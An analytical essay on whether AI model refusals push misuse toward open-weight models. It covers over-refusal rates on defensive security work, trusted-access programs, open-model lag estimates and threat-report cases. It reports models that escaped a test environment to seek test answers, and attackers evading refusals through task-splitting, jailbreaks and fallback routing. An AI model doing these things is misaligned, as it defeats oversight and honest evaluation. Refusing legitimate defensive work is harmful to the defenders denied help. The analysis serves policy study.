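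Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that the models had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the tests. So the attacker was not a criminal who had moved to an open-weight model. The incident shows that refusals can obstruct a defender, but it provides no evidence on whether refusals stop attackers.

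Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or its account flagged. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has opposed restrictions on them before. In its disclosure, the company was more cautious, calling the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to choose and vet a model they could run themselves before they needed it.

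That advice is easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most companies. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small firm without powerful hardware would be left helpless, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is true, the firm would have to buy them and learn to use them before a break-in. Sherman adds that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused. But Hugging Face might still have tried an American open-weight model, though perhaps a weaker one.

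### How often do models refuse legitimate security work?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All requests came from defenders in an authorised exercise, so any refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

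The models refused some of the most important tasks most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. Hugging Face was also analysing a log, but its log was full of attack code, which illustrates that refusals depend on the material as well as the task.

Students who said they were authorised got refusals 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. People may mention authorisation mainly when they ask for something risky, which would explain part of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements without changing the tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have increased refusals. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as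 a trick.

Avoiding suspicious words would not fully solve the problem. The models refused 30.5% of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those without. But Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a representation of each request's overall meaning than from the presence of such terms or of claims to be authorised. The models seem to have reacted to anything that resembled harmful content, which a lot of defensive work does.

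These figures are a poor guide to current refusal rates because the models date from 2024. They also overstate how often defenders got no help, since Campbell and colleagues counted vague or generic advice as a refusal. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or ask a colleague. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous defensive agents, which may instead fail silently and leave a system exposed.

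Fable 5 is more recent, and its filters are much stricter. When it launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, only Anthropic's own apps switch to Claude Opus 4.8 automatically. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback.

Outside testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its questions on biology and cybersecurity.

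These results are compatible with Anthropic's average because most people don't do security work. If 3% of sessions involved it, the filters could interrupt every one and still trigger in fewer than 5% of all sessions, so a security analyst learns little from the average. Falling back to Opus 4.8 doesn't guarantee an answer either, because that model has its own cyber safeguards.

Anthropic has kept this approach in its later models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Everyone can still use the models for routine tasks such as reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts.

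Individual complaints show what the blocks are like but not how common they are. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that an earlier message could cause Claude to reject a simple follow-up, so researchers had to restart their sessions. David Sacks's example, the 15 bugs that Kimi K3 reportedly fixed, comes from a single developer's account. The developer put the cost at $250, according to SiliconANGLE. Other developers might have met fewer refusals with different code or wording. A survey of security teams could measure how often refusals delay their work and whether they then rephrase the request, apply for access or switch models.

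### How does trusted access work?

If attackers can type "I am authorised" as easily as defenders can, somebody has to check the claim outside the conversation. Trusted access schemes do this before relaxing the filters on an account. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these schemes to the checks banks run on customers, which are stricter for those who seem riskier.

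OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also gave vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security tasks.

Anthropic gave organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. It also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing started with eleven partners, according to AppSec Santa (2026), and grew to about 200 organisations in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). These figures don't show how many defenders were turned down or never applied.

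In October Anthropic opened Mythos to members of the Cyber Verification Program and divided it into three tiers. The table gives the terms from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks its own or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
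| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Identity, description of the work, account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, building exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of the team's skills and legitimacy, and staff background checks | Two weeks, but running late |
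| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps members' data, with some exceptions, to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. Some acts, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier.

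Vetting solves part of the problem. Claude at first blocked the practitioner behind AppSec Santa from studying a worm, a kind of malware that spreads by itself, but allowed work on the same worm once Anthropic had approved the practitioner's application. This is only one success, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals during permitted work. A team would have to practise with realistic attack material to find out whether its access is good enough for an emergency.

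### What changed after July 2026?

Both companies widened access within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. In August OpenAI offered its partners two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for more sensitive jobs such as mock attacks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the partners. The partners can use the models to help customers respond to incidents, but the customers never get direct access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* adds that OpenAI reserved a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users.

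Anthropic also offers customers the results of a dangerous model without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't instruct Mythos to build an attack. This should help many companies prevent break-ins, but a code scanner can't replace a model that can study the logs from an intrusion.

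The incident may have sped up these changes, but it probably wasn't the only reason for them. Anthropic had announced plans for a broader trusted access scheme for Mythos 5 in June, before the break-in.

### Who do the schemes leave out?

A team that applies only after a break-in will usually be too late. Hugging Face analysed its log in hours, while even Anthropic's fastest tier has a two-day target for applications. An administrator may then have to turn the access on, and customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five business days more. Teams can avoid this delay by applying in advance, which takes much less work than setting up GLM-5.2. A company that has done neither can hire one of OpenAI's partners, if it can afford to.

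Small teams have a harder time proving they are legitimate. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to keep out criminals posing as testers, but they also exclude honest new firms that lack those credentials.

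Both companies offer small teams other help. Anthropic (2026) gives open-source projects free security scans and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure such software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Subsidies make the models cheaper to use, but don't help applicants who lack the evidence required for access.

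Foreign teams may be unable to qualify, whatever evidence they have. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Access abroad is growing, though. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from 15 countries, and Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, reports that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine in September. But an open-weight model may still be the best legal option for a security team in a country that Anthropic considers too risky.

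Some defenders would choose an open model even if no closed one refused them, because they can run it without sending sensitive data to another company. A log of a break-in may contain passwords, customers' records and details of flaws that the company has not yet fixed. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems. Trusted access to a closed model can require defenders to let the provider store their data. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements prevented Anthropic from doing so. Anthropic has since made exceptions for some of them and plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

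When a refusal does push a security team onto its own machines, the effect depends mostly on how good its replacement model is. The team may lose only the time it takes to switch if that model is good enough, but otherwise it may miss something that the restricted model would have found.

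## How far behind the frontier are the models people can switch to?

If the best open-weight model is nearly as good as a closed model, losing access to the closed model does less harm to a security team but also hinders a criminal less. If there were no capability lag, a restriction would withhold nothing from anyone willing to switch, and O would be at least as large as F in the break-even formula. If the lag were several years, people who switched would get a much weaker tool, so the restriction could keep most of its benefit even if nearly everyone switched.

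Estimates from 2026 range from just over one month to eight, partly because they measure different things.

### How do researchers measure the lag?

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. For example, the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. By this method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

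Small differences in scores can change the estimated lag a lot. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, the first closed model to match it would have been GPT-5, which is from August 2025 and has a score of 150, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the uncertainty in its score is much larger than 1.6 points. An average over several models is therefore more reliable than a comparison of two.

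Researchers also need a fair way to combine easy benchmarks with hard ones. Epoch and CAISI (2026) both adapt item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question together. In CAISI's version, AI models are the students, and the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If θ is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all its test results. Because the method allows for difficulty, it can compare models that took different sets of tests.

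### What are the estimates?

The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from CAISI, and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source | Published | What it compares with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
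| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the best open model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Epoch's two overall estimates of the lag are close, and so are the corresponding gaps in score, which were about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's figures seem to show the lag doubling in a year only because the last one covers cybersecurity alone.

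AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and that it has since shrunk. Its 2026 estimate is a range partly because the lag depends on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

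*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first important closed models of each new era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are little evidence for that, and six months is well over half of 8.5. Their explanation of the pattern is more useful. A closed lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the lag then shrinks as other developers work out how it did so. If this is right, the lag may grow again at the next jump.

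All these figures are for the best open-weight models, which most people can't run at home. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Someone who leaves a closed model to avoid all monitoring may therefore have to accept a longer lag than someone who uses a hosted open model.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3's performance had overturned the usual view that China lagged by six to eight months, according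 to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's overall index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026)).

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates a lag of 1.2–1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4–5.3 months on Epoch's, where Kimi K3's preliminary score fell between those of closed models from February and March. Artificial Analysis gives agents and short coding problems 58% of the weight in its index, so the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. The newsletter Interconnects, which was much more impressed by Kimi K3, put the lag at three to five months.

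Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none. In AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 was close to a full substitute for a frontier model for someone who wanted to build a website, but not for someone who wanted to break into a company. Labs restrict their models mainly because of hacking.

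### Why do the estimates disagree?

The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated gap by several months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, compared with eight on CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, but scaling01 notes that none of them covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Those results therefore cannot show whether Kimi K3 could substitute for frontier models in the areas where labs most want to withhold abilities.

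Developers can also tune a model to public tests by training it on similar tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions. On a private programming test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The difference doesn't prove that Z.ai tuned GLM-5.2 to the public test, because that test may have become too easy to separate strong models. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

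Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may make an open model's abilities uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason Kimi K3 did worse on cyber tests than its public benchmarks would suggest. This is plausible, since closed models refuse many of the requests whose answers would teach another model to carry out cyberattacks. But in Interconnects' view, distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, and scaling01 acknowledges that the extent of the distillation is unknown.

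If distillation matters, restrictions could lengthen the lag, because developers need a model's outputs to distill it. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, it also kept the model's outputs from most of its rivals. The break-even formula leaves out this possible benefit. Labs can also make distillation harder without restricting ordinary users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced several such measures in October.

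Most estimates of the lag count from a closed model's public release, but labs have the model earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open developers also hold models back, but usually for less time, so the technical gap between open and closed developers is probably larger than these estimates.

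Measuring the lag from release dates also makes it look shorter when a closed lab delays a release. If the lab holds a model back for two months and an open developer matches it on the same day as it otherwise would have, the measured lag falls by two months even though the open developer is no faster. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American labs were holding back their most capable models. When critics cite a short lag as evidence that restrictions are pointless, the restrictions themselves may have made the lag look short.

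### Why can an average lag mislead?

A model's average score is only a rough guide to whether it can do the particular job an attacker needs. Kimi K3 usually stalled about halfway through the simulated network attack, but in one of ten runs it completed all 32 steps. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real network would be harder, because it might have active defenders whom a failed attempt could alert. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

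Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A lag of six or seven months in average cyber ability does not protect Firefox users from this attack.

Suppose an attack requires a certain level of ability. A closed model reaches that level in January, and open models lag by six months, so an open model reaches it in July. The table shows when an attacker who is willing and able to switch could first use a model for the attack.

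| What the closed lab does | When the attacker gets the ability | How long the restriction withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without restrictions | January | Not at all |
| Delays the release by two months | March | Two months |
| Delays the release by eight months | July | Six months |
| Refuses such requests permanently | July | Six months |

A restriction stops this attacker for the length of the delay or the lag, whichever is shorter. A permanent refusal therefore amounts to a six-month delay, although it may keep stopping people who can't or won't switch. Refusals can also withhold each new ability of the lab's later models for about six months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Interconnects, which generally supports open models, calls it a "natural buffer".

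The example also suggests that refusing tasks that open models have long been able to do inconveniences defenders without stopping attackers who switch. A filter that blocks nearly all security work may therefore delay attackers by six months on the hardest tasks and not at all on the easier ones. Narrower filters would spare defenders some of this inconvenience, if the lab could tell the harder tasks from the easier ones.

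The six months in the example is a forecast of how long open models will take to reach a level that closed models have just reached. Published lags usually measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, and the two figures can differ considerably. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind but expected Chinese models to need nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. AISI also warned that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of when open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

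Four months after Mythos Preview came out, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had outperformed the newer Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch AI's broader measure puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. Both results can be correct, because a model may match the frontier on one test and trail it on most others. There is also little reason to expect a steady six-month gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap had ranged from four months to 14.

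### What if developers stop releasing strong open models?

The example assumes that somebody publishes an open model in July. Most of the strongest open models come from China, and the Chinese government has considered restricting them. In July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would only have to register basic open tools, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*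 (2026) reported that policy analysts thought the rules might be about to change.

Nine days after the Reuters report, China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave a speech calling for the country to encourage open source. Interconnects interpreted this as a clear commitment to open models. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointing out that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two aims. In Webster's view, fear of dissidents is unlikely to make the government stop open releases, because it already monitors the Chinese internet so closely, but a growing threat of cyberattacks on China itself might.

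The releases have continued so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule, and in November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. The Chinese state owns both People's Daily and Xinhua, and their enthusiastic coverage suggests that Beijing still approves of the releases.

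If China halted open releases, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. If the halt came in August, after an open model had reached the level in the example, attackers could keep using that model. If it came in April, a closed lab's refusal might keep the ability from attackers well beyond July. The lag would then grow by about a month every month until developers in another country published something better, although users could still improve the old models with extra training and better tools.

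Developers outside China publish strong models, but they have not kept up with the Chinese ones. Interconnects judged Inkling, Thinking Machines' first model, to be strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. It also expects open models to pass every important level of ability eventually, regardless of the law. On that view, if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, defenders would have more time, but no restriction would become permanent. Security teams whose requests are refused by closed models would also have only an ageing open model to turn to, so they would depend more on getting trusted access.

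## Which malicious users can switch to open models?

The diversion share probably varies a great deal between kinds of attacker. Some need an ability that open models don't yet have. Attackers also differ in their money, hardware and skill, and in whether they keep trying after a refusal.

Much of the evidence about which models attackers choose comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. These reports are detailed, but they mostly cover people who were still using the companies' own models.

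### What does it take to switch?

Attackers can run an open model at home, where no company can see their requests, but they usually have to use a small one. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports that members have begun sharing jailbreaks for open models that run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because nobody else can update the user's copy of the model. But these models are generally slower and far less useful than commercial ones, and they need a lot of computing power.

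An attacker who lacks the hardware to run an open model can use a hosted one with only an account and a little money. But the host could monitor the requests, ban the account or give its records to the police.

A hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai accepted that risk in 2026. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the hacker had set up several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The hacker used DeepSeek's model, through DeepSeek's own service, to run the automated attacks. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

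None of the hacker's automated attacks worked, while manual attacks stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. But the automated attacks failed because of how the targets were set up, so a frontier model might have failed too.

### Impulsive individuals

Someone who wants to frighten an ex-partner in a moment of anger doesn't need a very capable model, and an open model can write the threat as well as a closed one. Switching costs almost nothing if the person uses a free chat app. But they may not know which app would help, and they may calm down before they find out. Hosted open models usually keep their trained refusals, so the first one they try may also refuse.

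Threat reports provide little evidence about whether people who ask a single harmful question and leave switch to open models, because companies tend to publish only notable cases. If such a person leaves after a refusal, the lab also can't tell whether they gave up or went to DeepSeek.

The forum study found many requests for free access to criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, although anyone could already download an open model for free. This suggests that the people asking either didn't know how to set one up or didn't want to make the effort. If setup deters people who have sought out a crime forum, someone acting on impulse is even less likely to attempt it.

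### Fraudsters, spammers and propagandists

Most fraud and spam requires fluent writing in large quantities, which open models have been able to produce for years. Fraudsters can also easily tell whether a cheaper model is good enough by counting how many victims reply.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 fake personas, which were used to chat with at least 25,000 real people. The studio also paid people to chat with users, and a small model from another company suggested replies for these workers.

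Claude almost never refused, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app. The studio therefore only had to get around bans, which it did by buying access through resellers and rotating accounts. If Anthropic had locked it out permanently, the studio could probably have moved the conversations to an open model without losing much, since a small model was already writing some of its messages.

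Propagandists also tend to return to closed models after a ban. One operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, one after another, to produce fake news. In another case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about people who kept returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found an operation producing Kenyan political posts on Claude.

Restrictions may prevent little harm in these cases, so switching to open models would undo little. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda attracted little or no genuine interest, except where state broadcasters already had an audience. A better model would not have fixed that lack of interest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. Such a network would go on defrauding people without any model. In the break-even formula, Z is already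 close to F, so neither the restriction nor the switch changes the total harm much.

### Organised cybercriminals

Hacking requires a more capable model than fraud does. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Lawfare judged that open-weight models could speed up an expert's work but could not run a whole campaign unaided. Professional criminals often have the skill to use open models and the patience to look for them, yet many go to considerable trouble to keep using closed ones.

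Some malicious users steal access to AI models. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays the bill and appears to be making the requests. The attacker can keep using the model even if their own account is banned, so they have less reason to move to an open model.

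Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never reached it. The criminal may have planned to resell the access, but probably would not have made this effort if they thought free open models were just as good.

Other attackers open new accounts. OpenAI banned Russian-speaking malware developers who were managing several ChatGPT accounts. Some attackers write malware that calls a closed model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends requests to Gemini for instructions on operating the victim's phone. Relying on Gemini gave Google a way to interfere with PromptSpy that it would not have had if the program had used an open model on the attacker's own server.

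Refusals can also fail to stop attackers from using a closed model. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building malware, but it refused less consistently when the group split the work into smaller, more innocent-looking requests. For attackers like these, changing their prompts may work better than switching to an open model.

Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse that Anthropic described involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Fable or Mythos-class models. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers from using the stronger models, which would be displacement within one lab. But most attackers had little or no opportunity to use them, because Fable 5 came out more than six months into the nine-month period that Anthropic covered and only trusted partners could use Mythos.

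### What are criminal chatbots made of?

Sellers on criminal forums advertise chatbots that will supposedly help with any crime, but many are ordinary models under another name. Restrictions on ordinary models therefore matter more than they would if these chatbots were powerful models built for criminals.

In February 2026, Google reported that one such service, Xanthorox, was advertised as an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Cloud Wars adds that Xanthorox's sellers described it as private and self-hosted, although it used products including Gemini. Buyers were therefore still sending their requests to a big AI company. A closed lab can disrupt all of such a service's customers at once by tightening its safeguards or closing the seller's accounts.

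Other services do use open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and collected 16,106 listings. Of these, 62.5% promoted apps built on such models, including versions of WormGPT that sellers said used GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021. In other listings, skilled members explained how to build a private chatbot from uncensored models instead of buying one.

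A listing does not mean that anyone uses the product. The more recent forum study found surprisingly little discussion of active use beyond members directing newcomers to these models. People posted excitedly about chatbots that would talk about crime, but the conversations they shared were mostly very general. New criminal models appeared on most major forums until late 2024, and one that received a lot of press coverage soon left the market.

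Criminals can also buy access to frontier models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Some sellers cheat their customers. One group that Anthropic investigated sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

### State-backed groups

State-backed groups are best equipped to switch. They can afford to run the largest open-weight models on their own servers, where no foreign company can see their requests. They also have an unusually strong reason to switch, because an American company that catches them may tell the American government.

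Many malicious users still use closed American models. Anthropic found a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence using Claude at every stage of its spying on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a Chinese group using software that can pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. These groups presumably find closed models better or more convenient, and the threat of a ban does not deter them because they can open more accounts.

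Some malicious users combine open and closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who worked on a large propaganda campaign. According to VPN Central, the campaign used local copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 for monitoring, while the user had ChatGPT edit progress reports. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help with a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The smear campaign went ahead anyway, and the user later had ChatGPT polish a report on it. Another model, or some of the propaganda campaign's hundreds of human operators, could have done the work that ChatGPT refused to do.

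A group may also need a closed model only while it builds something. A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses AI models on its own servers, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant. Restricting access earlier could have made the system harder to build.

### People seeking biological or chemical weapons

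Building a biological or chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a model can supply only some of what an attacker lacks. How much its help matters depends on the attacker's expertise. A novice may need it to explain things that any trained scientist knows, while a scientist may want help planning new research or analysing the results.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Open models have since overtaken many of those models on general tests, so the same doubt probably applies to them, and anyone can download them and remove their refusals.

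The tests of open models described earlier support the same conclusion, but they measured only the models' knowledge and which questions they would answer. To measure the danger, researchers would need to give some novices an open model and others only ordinary internet access, then compare how well they carried out harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Good scores would not mean that a novice could make one, but they would be much more informative than multiple-choice answers.

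An open model may also know less about dangerous biology than its general ability suggests. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers removed risky biology texts from the training data, and the resulting models knew much less about the subject. A similar attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Distillation could also undermine this approach. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers were about biology.

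All five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines and treatments. The cases therefore reveal little about terrorists, but they show how skilled researchers respond to a refusal.

In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later tested an updated version to check that refused prompts reached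 a more permissive model. Anthropic did not identify the other models, which may have been open or closed, but the case is unusually direct evidence that users can redirect refused requests to another model.

By contrast, a bird flu researcher stayed with Claude for weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weak ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The best open models of the time were probably more capable than either. Perhaps the researcher preferred a familiar tool, or was also using other models that Anthropic couldn't see.

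### Why is successful switching hard to see?

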